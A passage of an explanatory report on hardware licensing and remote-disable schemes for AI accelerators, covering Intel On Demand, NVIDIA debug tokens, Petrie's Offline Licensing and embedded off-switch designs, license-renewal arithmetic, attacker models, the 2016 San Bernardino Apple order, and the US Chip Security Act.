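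Intel also offered licenses with charges based on use. The processor recorded how much the customer used each feature. Software could read this record as a certificate, and Intel could then bill the customer. The kernel documentation does not describe features switching off after a certain amount of use.

Intel has apparently abandoned its On Demand program. It archived the program's public software project on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot, and removed most of the related documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that Intel's newer Xeon 6 processors don't have On Demand. Both reports infer the program's end from these signs and quote no announcement by Intel.

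Licensing for single processors evidently worked well enough to sell, but many customers disliked it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* attributes the criticism to customers feeling that they were paying twice, because the circuits were already in processors they had bought. A maker of AI accelerators that required licenses for ordinary operation could expect stronger objections, especially if its competitors did not require them.

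### Tokens that unlock debugging

NVIDIA already uses signed permissions with a challenge from the device for some of its network hardware. A debug token lets engineers use test firmware or debugging functions that a device normally blocks. NVIDIA's configuration tool supports several types of token, including ordinary debug tokens and "challenge based" ones. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the ConnectX-7 adapter and the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, support the challenge-based type.

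NVIDIA describes a tool that uses data from the device to prepare a token file for signing and installation. If the device generates a new challenge each time, as the name suggests, this is the same exchange as in an iPhone restore. Since a 2024 release, the tool can also read the challenge from a saved file instead of the device (NVIDIA, 2024). An engineer can therefore prepare the token on a computer that is not connected to the device, much as in the courier arrangement for isolated data centers.

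These tools cover switches, adapters and cables, not GPUs, but they show that a maker of data-center hardware can issue permissions in response to a device's challenge. Debug tokens grant extra powers to a few devices, and a device without one works normally. If normal operation required a token, every customer would depend on a request that is now rare. Debug tokens would also be a risk in a system meant to restrict owners, since test firmware might lack the restriction, so a verifier would need to check the debugging state in each chip's attestation.

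The table compares these systems with Apple's phones. "Live server" means that the maker's server must take part at the time.

| System | Bound to one chip | Fresh nonce | Live server needed | Can expire | Can block operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's phones, tickets | Yes | Yes | For each installation | No | Blocks new installations, but not firmware already installed |
| NVIDIA GPUs, firmware signature | No | No | No | No expiry described | Yes, unsigned firmware does not start |
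| NVIDIA GPUs, attestation | Yes | Yes, from the verifier | Usually | Yes, NVIDIA can revoke certificates | Only customers' programs in confidential mode |
| RTX 3060 driver, early 2021 | No | None known | No | No | Slows mining only |
| Intel On Demand | Yes | None described | To obtain a key | Not if permanent | Only the features under license |
| NVIDIA network devices, challenge-based debug tokens | Yes | Apparently | To obtain a signature | Unclear | No, they unlock extra functions |

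## How per-chip authorization of AI accelerators could work

No system now in use lets a chip maker stop an AI accelerator that an uncooperative owner is already running. Whether per-chip approval could do this depends mainly on when the chip needs approval. An iPhone needs approval each time it installs firmware, but an accelerator could also need it each time it starts, or repeatedly while it runs.

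### When the chip needs approval

In all three cases, the exchange with the signer can work as it does in an iPhone restore, with a signed answer tied to one chip, one nonce and one set of firmware. The designs differ in how long the chip accepts that answer.

If a chip gets approval for firmware at installation, it reuses that approval every time it starts. Refusing approval blocks new firmware, but the old firmware keeps running.

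If a chip needs approval at every start, it discards the approval when it loses power and generates a new nonce the next time. A refusal therefore takes effect only at the next restart, which the owner can put off, perhaps for months if the power is steady and nothing fails. A crash can also force an honest operator to restart a chip while the signer is down, and the chip then stays off until the signer returns.

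A usage license adds a limit to the signed answer, such as a number of hours or operations. A meter in the chip counts down from that limit, and at zero the chip stops or slows down until it gets another license. Refusing a new license therefore takes effect once the chip has used up its remaining allowance, whether or not anyone restarts the chip.

Suppose an approved buyer receives an accelerator in January and a smuggler takes it abroad in March. The signer finds out and refuses every request for that chip from April 1.

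| Design | What the refusal prevents | When the chip stops |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at installation | Installing other firmware | Never, unless the firmware needs reinstalling |
| Approval at every start | Starting again | At the next restart, perhaps months later |
| 30-day usage license, last renewed on March 25 | Renewing the license | By April 24 if it runs continuously |

Apple-style firmware signing alone would therefore not stop someone from using a smuggled chip that never updates. The chip would keep running at full speed on its existing firmware. Later AI software may stop working with that firmware, but a regulator could hardly count on that happening.

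Approval at installation could still be part of a stronger system. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, proposes a hardened security module for data-center AI chips. The module would stop a chip from running unless its firmware was up to date and it had a current operating license, if the rules required one. Owners could no longer keep using a chip without updating it, the way some iPhone owners do with their phones.

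### Offline Licensing, a design for existing chips

In January 2024, reports by CNAS and RAND, another American think tank, proposed a usage license under the name Offline Licensing. The chip checks the license itself, so it needs no network connection while it works. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) develops a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update.

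The chip needs three features for this: a check that rejects firmware the maker hasn't signed, a rollback counter, and some memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot easily rewrite. NVIDIA's product brief for its H100, a Hopper GPU, lists the first two. Petrie infers the third, because a rollback counter needs such memory, but could not tell how much of it is free. The brief also makes it more likely that the Hopper hardware itself refuses old firmware, which NVIDIA's compatibility notes did not make clear.

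A license is a small file that the regulator signs. It contains a chip ID, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 500,000 seconds, or just under six days, on a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles per second.

The firmware uses the license like this:

1. After secure boot, it looks for a license in the chip's memory.
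2. It checks the chip ID, the license number and the regulator's signature, and makes sure that the allowance is a sensible amount. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the maker's signature protects it from changes.
3. If everything is in order, the firmware records the license number as used and adds the allowance to the meter.
4. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing.

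If *n* is the number of the new license and *m* the highest number the chip has used so far, the chip accepts the license only if

*n* > *m*

This is similar to the rule for a rollback counter, but it applies to licenses instead of firmware versions. It doesn't need a nonce to prevent reuse, so a regulator can issue licenses without first receiving data from the chip.

The rule works only if the owner can't restore the memory that stores *m* to an earlier state. With ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the contents, use a license, and then write the old contents back, making the license look unused. Signing the record wouldn't help, because the old record has a valid signature too. Petrie's better option is to burn each use into fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare ones.

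That shortage sets a minimum length for licenses. With 100 fuses, one per license, a chip that should last five years needs licenses of at least 18 days. In this design, the chip also loses the rest of its allowance when it is switched off, so every restart uses up a license and a fuse. A chip that restarted weekly would use up 100 fuses in less than two years.

Petrie describes a variant for chips without suitable memory. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request with random data, and the regulator responds by approving a set number of operations. The chip doesn't need to keep a record of old licenses, but the operator has to reach the regulator after every restart.

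Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. The firmware should be simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining because it doesn't have to distinguish between types of workload. New chips could leave the factory with the licensing firmware installed and their counters already raised.

Licensing is harder to impose on chips already sold, because their owners can avoid needing a license by not installing the firmware. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of future chip purchases or the warranty. Attestation would prove that the owner has raised the counter. These measures work on companies that want to keep buying chips, but do little about chips that have already disappeared.

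Petrie also notes that a counter doesn't stop a chip that has missed a fix from accepting a flawed release newer than its stored number. A signer like Apple's could refuse that release, so a system of usage licenses would still benefit from live approval of installations.

### Thousands of locks in one chip

Firmware licensing has a single point of failure, because whoever gets past the firmware check once can run anything. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the check over thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, inside the chip.

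Each block controls a minor but necessary part of the chip's work, such as a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of an address. Whenever the chip powers on, the block starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authorizer, who signs a license for each. A block that receives a valid license increases its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part and the chip's results become useless.

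An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie sees this as reversing the usual position in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack.

The blocks are small. The largest part is a circuit for checking signatures, with about 9,000 logic gates, and the whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would have

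10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The random number generator takes only about 70 transistors. With nonces of 128 bits, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an old license will practically never fit a new nonce.

The public key is part of the block's wiring, and in the main version the block stores no secret. This leaves an attacker nothing to extract, but it also means the block can't prove which chip it belongs to. The authorizer would be signing nonces of unknown origin, and an approved operator could submit nonces from smuggled chips in place of those from its own idle or broken ones. A similar gap in Apple's system was exploited by saurik's server. Petrie sketches another version in which each block shares a secret key with the authorizer, which would identify the block but give an attacker a secret to extract.

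A third version uses no cryptography, to guard against a breakthrough in code-breaking. The maker burns 10,000 secret bits into the block and gives the authorizer a copy. For each license, the block picks 50 of the bits at random and accepts the license only if the answer gets all 50 right. After five years and about 100 licenses, the owner has seen at most 5,000 bits, half of the secret. On average, 25 of the next 50 bits are then still unknown, which leaves 2²⁵ combinations. Petrie estimates that this gives about a year of protection if the owner can make one guess per second.

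That is too optimistic if the owner can get a new challenge after each wrong guess. For each requested bit, the owner either knows the answer or has an even chance of guessing it, so a single attempt succeeds with a probability of about

(1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2)⁵⁰ = (3/4)⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.8 million

At two seconds per attempt, the owner would need about six weeks on average. A larger secret or a longer delay would repair this.

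Licensing every block separately also adds a lot of work for the authorizer. Petrie calculates that if a million chips had 1,000 blocks each and every block needed two licenses per day, the authorizer would have to produce 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 per second. Signing a whole list of nonces at once could reduce the load, but each block would then need extra circuits to find its own nonce in the list.

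### What engineers have built so far

Apple has used approval at installation since 2009, and Intel sold licenses for individual processors, though mainly to unlock extra features. Neither of Petrie's two designs for AI chips has been built. In April 2026, Ansari still listed hardware off-switches among mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could develop adequate security in 18 months to 4 years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adding new circuits to all leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the previous generation of chips would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A developer could therefore keep using chips without a lock for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers begin. The same report mentions one prototype, which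 measures a chip's power use but doesn't control the chip.

More recent work concerns what a chip should do when it has no valid license. Stopping the chip completely also halts harmless uses, such as a hospital's image analysis. In the RAND version of Offline Licensing, as Ansari describes it, an unlicensed GPU drops to 1 percent of its performance.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and colleagues tested finer controls on a simulated NVIDIA A100. They restricted parts of the chip's memory system while it ran typical calculations from large language models. Delaying access to the L2 cache, a fast memory shared by the whole chip, cut performance by up to 80 percent during text generation but hardly affected prompt reading. Shrinking the cache slowed prompt reading more than text generation, so a chipmaker would have to combine controls to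 slow both. The added circuits were small, with fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements.

An 80 percent cut may be too mild for enforcement, because an owner could make up for it with five times as many chips. Making up for a fallback to 1 percent would take a hundred times as many. Ma and colleagues also simulated only running finished models, not training them, and they assume that attackers cannot alter the chip.

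*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a module that disables or slows a GPU when a trusted outside monitor sends it an authenticated message. This suits an operator who worries about the AI model running on the chip, but a hostile owner could block the message. Petrie's blocks avoid that problem because they stop when messages don't arrive.

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) assume that the license works and study who should decide on renewals. In their mathematical model, the people affected by an AI agent vote with a special currency on how much computing it may use, and a signed license enforces the result.

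### Choosing how long a license lasts

Let *N* chips have licenses that last *L* days, and let each chip renew every *R* days, before the old license runs out. A renewal replaces whatever is left of the old license. Three results follow for chips that run continuously:

- The server signs *N*/*R* licenses a day.
- A chip that was just about to renew when the server failed has *L* − *R* days left, so every chip survives an outage of that length.
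- A chip that renewed just before the signer decided to refuse it can run for another *L* days.

For 10 million chips, two sets of values give very different systems. The third row keeps the short license but renews it more often.

| License lasts (*L*) | Renewal every (*R*) | Signatures per second | Outage that every chip survives | Longest run after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 7.7 | 15 days | 30 days |
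| 2 days | 1 day | 116 | 24 hours | 2 days |
| 2 days | 6 hours | 463 | 42 hours | 2 days |

Apple's lapse of July 2026 lasted about a day, or 31 hours on the least favorable reading of the reports. Take 31 hours as the test. With 30-day licenses, no chip that stayed on would have noticed. With 2-day licenses and daily renewal, each chip would have had between 24 and 48 hours left when the server failed. If renewals were spread evenly over the day, the chips with less than 31 hours left would have been

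(31 − 24) / 24 ≈ 29 percent

of the total, so about 2.9 million chips would have stopped, some of them for seven hours. A training run that uses thousands of chips together would almost certainly have lost some of them.

After the repair, all 10 million chips would still have been overdue, and a server with no spare capacity would have needed another day to renew them. Renewing every six hours would have kept every chip authorized through the 31 hours, but would have required four times as many signatures.

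More frequent renewal helps only up to a point, because *L* − *R* stays below *L* however small *R* is. If a regulator wants refused chips to stop within two days, approved chips can't keep running through an outage of more than two days, because a refused renewal and a failed one affect a chip the same way. A regulator could vary the license length by owner, with long licenses for companies it can inspect and short ones for exports to places where smuggling is common.

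The calculation leaves out restarts. In Petrie's embedded design, a chip that loses power also loses its allowance, so it needs a new license from the authorizer immediately, even if the old one had a month left. If chips restarted once every 30 days on average, about 4 percent of them would do so during a 31-hour outage. More than 400,000 of the 10 million chips would then be unable to run, even with 30-day licenses. The 2024 firmware design handles this better because a chip can store several licenses in its memory and use the next one when it restarts.

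### How hostile the owner is

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) quotes the CNAS report's definitions of adversarial settings, which are based on how much attackers would spend and whether they fear discovery. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and don't care whether they are discovered.

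A large cloud company subject to its own country's laws might be an example of the first, and firmware licensing could be enough for it. The company could probably pay for an attack on its chips, but it would need the help of many employees, and the harm from being caught could outweigh the value of the extra computing.

A covert attacker might try to disturb a chip electrically while it checks a signature, so that bad firmware passes. *Technical Options* notes that secure boot is vulnerable to such attacks and that repeating the check is a common defense. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes licenses as part of an international "pause button" for AI, also concedes that well-funded attackers may defeat firmware versions of these licenses. Petrie replies that a method that works in a laboratory may be too expensive or unreliable for the thousands of chips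 that a large AI project needs.

The need to stay hidden gives defenders another advantage. A tamper-evident enclosure doesn't prevent an attack but leaves marks that an inspector can find. Suppose an owner has altered 1,000 of 100,000 chips and inspectors examine 300 at random. The chance that they find at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

If the enclosure reveals only half of all alterations, the chance is still about 78 percent. Inspectors need access to the chips, though, so inspections don't help with smuggled chips whose location is unknown. A regulator can refuse to license those chips, but must rely on the chips themselves to resist attack.

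If an attacker doesn't mind leaving signs of tampering, the chip has to respond on its own. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that would wipe the chip's secret keys when it detected tampering, and could also destroy the chip by blowing many tiny fuses. Small security devices for banks and governments already have enclosures that erase keys, but AI accelerators give off far more heat, which has to escape through the enclosure. The tamper sensors may also need power while the chip is in transit or in storage.

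False alarms would be expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand destroyed its chip by mistake each year, a data center with 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 annually. O'Gara and colleagues list reliability among the conditions operators would set before accepting such enclosures.

Petrie proposes the embedded blocks as a defense against strong attackers. The main threat considered is a secret billion-dollar project, and a harder one is a government acting openly. Using many blocks helps only if they fail independently. Suppose an attack defeats any one check nine times out of ten. If the attacker had to defeat 1,000 checks at the same moment, the chance of success would be 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁶. But if the attacker could defeat them one at a time, and each stayed defeated, it would take only about 1,100 attempts. Blocks of the same design might also all fail for the same reason.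 Petrie therefore adds random timing, detectors that cancel a block's allowance when they sense interference, and a mixture of block designs.

Those are reasonable defenses, but nobody has tried them on a real accelerator. Petrie notes that the parts of a modern chip are too small for most common editing tools, but O'Gara and colleagues observe that tools for examining and altering chips are getting cheaper and better.

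Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access may also be able to extract the identity keys inside a chip and use them to fake its location. They instead identify GPUs by small physical differences, and correctly recognized up to 100 percent of them in small tests. A signer could perhaps use such fingerprints to check which chip a request comes from.

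Stealing the regulator's signing key would defeat all the locks at once. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several independent parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

### Stockpiles, meters and isolated sites

Usage licenses also have weaknesses that Apple's tickets don't, such as stockpiling. If a regulator issues twelve 30-day licenses at once to save paperwork, an owner can keep running the chip for almost a year after the regulator refuses to issue more. Before issuing new licenses, the regulator in Petrie's 2024 design would ask for attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

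A license tied to a fresh nonce is harder to save for later because it works only for the current request. In the embedded design, an owner could still build up a reserve, since each license adds to the block's allowance. The owner could obtain a few months' worth of licenses in one week and use up the allowance over those months, as long as the chip had power. The maker could prevent this by capping the allowance.

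The owner could also tamper with the meter that tracks use of the license. A license that ends on a certain date needs a clock that the owner can't set back and that keeps running when the chip has no power. Petrie avoids this requirement by measuring the allowance in clock cycles. Slowing the whole chip doesn't help the owner, because the chip then also does less work per second. The owner would need to slow only the meter. To prevent this, Petrie's design compares several clocks or other measurements in the chip and cancels the remaining allowance if they disagree. But an allowance in cycles doesn't expire while the chip is off, so an owner could store a chip with its unused licenses and start it years later.

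Isolated sites can use either of Petrie's designs, but the 2024 one suits them better. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that chips can check licenses entirely offline and that operators can renew the licenses by physical delivery. In the 2024 design, the operator sends a list of chip IDs once, and afterwards a courier only has to bring in new licenses. A 30-day license renewed every 15 days requires two deliveries a month, while a 2-day license requires one every day.

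The embedded design also needs data to travel out. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes per chip, so a site with 10,000 chips would send out about 100 megabytes of random numbers at each renewal. Security staff can't tell random numbers from encrypted secrets by looking at them, and Petrie acknowledges that isolated data centers may object. A power cut at an isolated site would return every block to zero, and no chip would work until a courier had taken out new nonces and come back with the licenses.

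Stored licenses would spare the site that wait, but they would also let an owner keep running its chips after being refused new licenses. The regulator has to decide how many licenses each site may store.

### A flaw that no update can repair

Firmware licensing depends on the boot ROM to reject firmware that lacks the license check. Apple could not repair the boot ROM flaw behind checkm8 in chips it had already sold. A similar flaw in an AI accelerator would let owners skip the license check on every chip of that generation and keep using those chips even if the regulator refused further licenses.

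Petrie's blocks check licenses separately from the boot ROM, so such a flaw would not by itself unlock them. But their circuits are just as permanent, and an error in one design would be repeated in thousands of places on every chip. This is another reason to mix several designs.

O'Gara and colleagues also think AI companies gain some protection by replacing their hardware quickly. If accelerators stay in use for about three years and each new generation fixes the known flaws, attackers have to keep starting over. It took about eight years for anyone to publish checkm8 or usbliter8, and most accelerators would be obsolete in that time. But a company that found a way to run its accelerators without a license would have a strong reason to keep it secret, so attacks could begin long before anyone published them.

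## Who can make the signer sign or refuse

A company that runs a per-device signing server can treat one device differently from others of the same model. Every request includes the device's chip ID, so Apple could refuse every request from one phone and still sign for the rest. It could also sign special firmware for only one phone, much as it approves researchers' own code on Security Research Devices.

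Anyone who can give Apple orders could also use its power to sign or refuse firmware. Refusal does little to a working iPhone, which needs approval only to install firmware. Signing firmware made for one person's phone could do much more, such as removing the protections on that person's data, without owners of other phones noticing. In 2016 the US government tried to make Apple produce firmware of this kind.

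### The San Bernardino order

In December 2015, an attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5C that one of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used for work. The FBI had a warrant, and the county, which owned the phone, agreed to a search, but the FBI did not have the passcode.

The passcode had four digits, which allows 10,000 combinations. Perino (2016), in *Declaration of Stacey Perino*, a statement by an FBI engineer, estimated that testing all of them electronically would take less than a day. But the phone imposed longer and longer delays after wrong guesses, and its owner could have set it to erase its data after ten. Ten guesses would have given the FBI a chance of only

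10 / 10,000 = 0.1 percent

The FBI also had to guess the passcode on the phone itself, because the encryption key depended on both the passcode and the secret UID inside the chip. It had a guessing program for the iPhone 3GS and 4, which it loaded through the boot ROM flaw in those models. It knew of no such flaw in the 5C, so it needed Apple's signature.

On February 16, 2016, Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI search a phone (*Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*, 2016). Apple had to disable automatic erasure, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove the software delays between guesses. The judge suggested a signed file that would run in the phone's memory without changing the stored data. Apple was to code the file with the phone's unique identifier so that it would run only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone at its own facility while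 the FBI entered passcodes remotely. The company had five business days to object.

The legal basis was the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, a court considers how closely a company is connected to the case, how much the order would burden it, and whether its help is necessary.

### What the chip ID could limit

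Perino argued that Apple's normal signing process already provided the limit the judge wanted. In the notation used earlier, Apple would sign the message

*M* = (chip type, board, Farook's chip ID, hash of nonce, hashes of the special firmware)

Replacing the chip ID with another phone's would invalidate the signature. As a second barrier, Perino proposed that the special firmware read the chip ID of the phone it was running on and quit if the ID was wrong.

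In its *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), the US Department of Justice concluded that even someone who stole the software from Apple could unlock only Farook's phone. It saw no reason why the software should ever leave Apple, which already protected its source code and signing key, whose loss would be far more dangerous.

This argument is sound for a stolen copy of the signed software, but Apple's objection was about what Apple itself could sign next. Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple engineer, explained the objection in a statement that Apple filed with *Supplemental Declaration of Nicola T. Hanna* (Hanna, 2016). Because Apple personalizes firmware only during installation, it could reuse the special firmware on a second iPhone 5C by putting that phone's chip ID and nonce hash into *M*, keeping the same firmware hashes, and signing again.

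Apple had estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to create the firmware, or 12 to 40 person-weeks of work. Neuenschwander thought that preparing it for another phone would probably take minutes. Perino's second barrier would add little work, since Apple would only have to change one number in the software before signing.

The chip ID therefore stops outsiders from reusing an approval, but it doesn't limit how many approvals a court can demand. Apple (2016) expected many more demands. It quoted FBI director James Comey, who had told Congress that the FBI would "of course" return to the courts in future cases, and a prosecutor who spoke of thousands of phones. It also asked what would distinguish this order from a later one for software that tracked a phone's location or listened in.

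The Department of Justice replied that a court should weigh only the burden of the order before it, and that later cases would depend on their own facts. Apple cited appeals court decisions that had considered future risks. Apple's prediction was well founded, given what Comey had said, but the two sides never settled whether the judge could take it into account.

Apple's warnings about theft were less convincing. It quoted security experts who compared a signed update "not truly limited to a single device" to a skeleton key, but the order required the update to be limited to one device. Susan Landau, a professor, made a better argument when she told Congress that routine use would make things too easy for a sophisticated enemy. Neuenschwander added that criminals might threaten the employees who built the software. A signer that handles special requests every day has more staff to bribe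 or deceive, and a forged request is less likely to stand out.

The Department of Justice also suggested in a footnote that Apple could, if it preferred, take the more drastic step of handing over its source code and private signing key and letting the FBI do the programming. The department stressed that it had not asked for this, but it cited a 2014 decision upholding penalties against a company for failing to obey an order that included surrendering an encryption key. Apple took the footnote as a threat. With the signing key, the government could have put any chip ID into *M*, so the limit to one phone would have depended on the government's restraint.

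### How the case ended

On March 21, the day before a hearing the judge had scheduled, the case was on hold after the government reported that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone, according to SiliconANGLE's *DoJ officially abandons Apple iPhone backdoor case* (2016). A week later, the US Department of Justice announced in its *Government's Status Report* (2016) that the FBI had the data and no longer needed Apple. The US attorney said this was the only reason for ending the case, according to McIntosh's *US unlocks San Bernardino killer's iPhone* (2016).

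On March 29, Judge Pym withdrew the February order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot, without ruling on Apple's objections (*Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016). JURIST's *DOJ drops case against Apple after unlocking iPhone* (2016) notes that a federal judge in New York had rejected a similar request in a drug case a month earlier, but that decision did not bind other courts. The San Bernardino case therefore left open whether a US court can make a company sign special firmware.

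Apple's arguments would help a signer of AI chip licenses much less. Apple pointed out that in earlier cases the telephone companies already had the tracing equipment the government wanted to use, whereas Apple would have to create a new operating system. A license server would be able to refuse chips from its first day, and an officer could comply with an order by adding one chip ID to a list. Apple also relied on a 1994 wiretapping law that protects providers of communication services from some design demands, but a chipmaker probably could not claim that protection.

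### What the Chip Security Act would require

The dispute over AI chips has so far been mostly about tracking where they are. A location check can indicate that a chip has left its approved site, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Disabling a chip requires another mechanism, such as a license that expires or a command that the chip must obey.

The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act of May 2025, is about location. According to the Senate text published by the US Congress, the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after the law takes effect to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" in the chips it covers. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from July 2025, names several acceptable methods:

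- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site
- regular certification by a company with US headquarters that it still controls all the chips
- a "ping" test between the chip and a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
- other methods that the Secretary approves

Only the ping test needs anything from the chip's firmware. The server sends a challenge, the chip answers, and the server measures the time *t* until the answer arrives. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and no signal is faster, so the distance *d* between the server and the chip satisfies

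*d* ≤ 300 × *t* / 2

with *t* in milliseconds. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer, unless someone extracts the chip's key and answers from another place.

An owner might also remove the test by reinstalling older firmware that lacks it. A chipmaker could protect the test with per-device approval or a rollback counter, but the draft's list includes neither. None of the listed methods would switch off a chip that stopped answering, so the response would come from officials. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a summary by supporters of the bill, describes mandatory reports about chips that may have been diverted and enforcement by the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

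Stronger controls could come later. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the Secretary would have a year to study further security mechanisms, including their reliability, their effect on performance and the cost of defeating them. The Secretary could then require some of them within another two years. Those could include an operating license or a shutdown function, but the bill leaves that choice to the Commerce Department.

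A House committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November 2026, senators were considering the bill and two others on chip security for the annual defense act. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to add three export control bills to the defense act, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Chip Security Act is probably one of those three.

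The AI Overwatch Act, the most prominent of the three, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A chipmaker could obey it without changing any firmware. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9 that criticism of Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, had increased support for the package.

### China's suspicion and NVIDIA's answer

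On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain possible back doors in the H20, a GPU NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' demand for location tracking and American experts who had said that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors.

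On August 5, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would try to take over any such control. Some people had pointed to the remote erasure of lost phones as a model, but Reber replied that this was an optional software feature that the user controls.

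That reply fits Apple's Find My service but not its firmware signing, which iPhone owners cannot turn off. Reber's statement also doesn't change the fact that NVIDIA decides which firmware its GPUs will run, so a government could try to make it sign a version with a new restriction. Owners could keep their old firmware. Because one signature works on every GPU of a type, they could also compare copies to see whether NVIDIA had given one customer something different. Per-chip approval would make it easier to target one owner.

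CNAS, whose 2024 report proposed operating licenses, says chip controls need neither back doors nor secret monitoring. Part of the disagreement is over the term "back door". Unlike a back door, a license can be disclosed to the buyer, but it still lets someone else stop the chip. A Chinese customer might object to that power even if NVIDIA documented it fully.

NVIDIA has been more open to location checks. In December 2025 it announced monitoring software for data centers that can help show where GPUs are. Customers choose whether to install it, and NVIDIA says the software cannot control the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, still called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

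However, Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private that they could track the location of chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine, so this is one politician's account. It also covers only location, not whether NVIDIA would build a chip that someone else could turn off.

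### Limits on the signer's power

A law that did create a signer for AI chips could also restrict what the signer may do. The table lists five possible limits.

| Limit | Abuse that it would prevent or expose | Does Apple's phone signing have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several parties | Prevents one official, thief or court from obtaining a signature alone | Apple describes nothing of the kind |
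| Public log of approved firmware | Exposes special firmware for one device | No, only Private Cloud Compute has one |
| Published rules for refusals | Expose refusals for political or commercial reasons | Partly: Apple says that it blocks old versions, but not when or with what exceptions |
| Appeal | Corrects mistaken or unfair refusals | Apple describes none for device owners |
| Open design | Exposes hidden shutdown functions and back doors | Partly: the ticket format is public, but the server's workings are not |

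Petrie's off-switch proposal includes the first limit but leaves open who the parties should be. Domestic regulators are one option, and countries that have signed an agreement are another. Suppose there are *n* parties and any *k* of them can sign. Someone who wants a wrongful approval must then win over *k* parties, while someone who wants to block a legitimate one needs

*n* − *k* + 1

because fewer than *k* are then left. If three of five parties must sign, either abuse takes three. If all five must sign, a wrongful approval takes five, but a single party can stop every chip by refusing to renew licenses. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier.

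The chips would have to check that enough parties had signed. If the rule existed only in the signer's software, a court could order the signer to change it. The parties should also be in different countries, or one government could compel enough of them. Petrie adds that an attacker who destroyed all copies of the keys would permanently disable the chips, and recommends encrypted backups in several places.

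A public log works best if the chip refuses to run any firmware that is not in the log. If iPhones had worked that way in 2016, Apple could not have obeyed the San Bernardino order without publishing the hash of the special firmware. Outsiders would have known that such firmware existed, though not necessarily which phone it was for. The log could leave out chip IDs, which would otherwise show competitors how many accelerators a company was running. But a refusal produces no signature, so a log of approvals would not show refusals. The signer would have to record them separately and give a reason for each.

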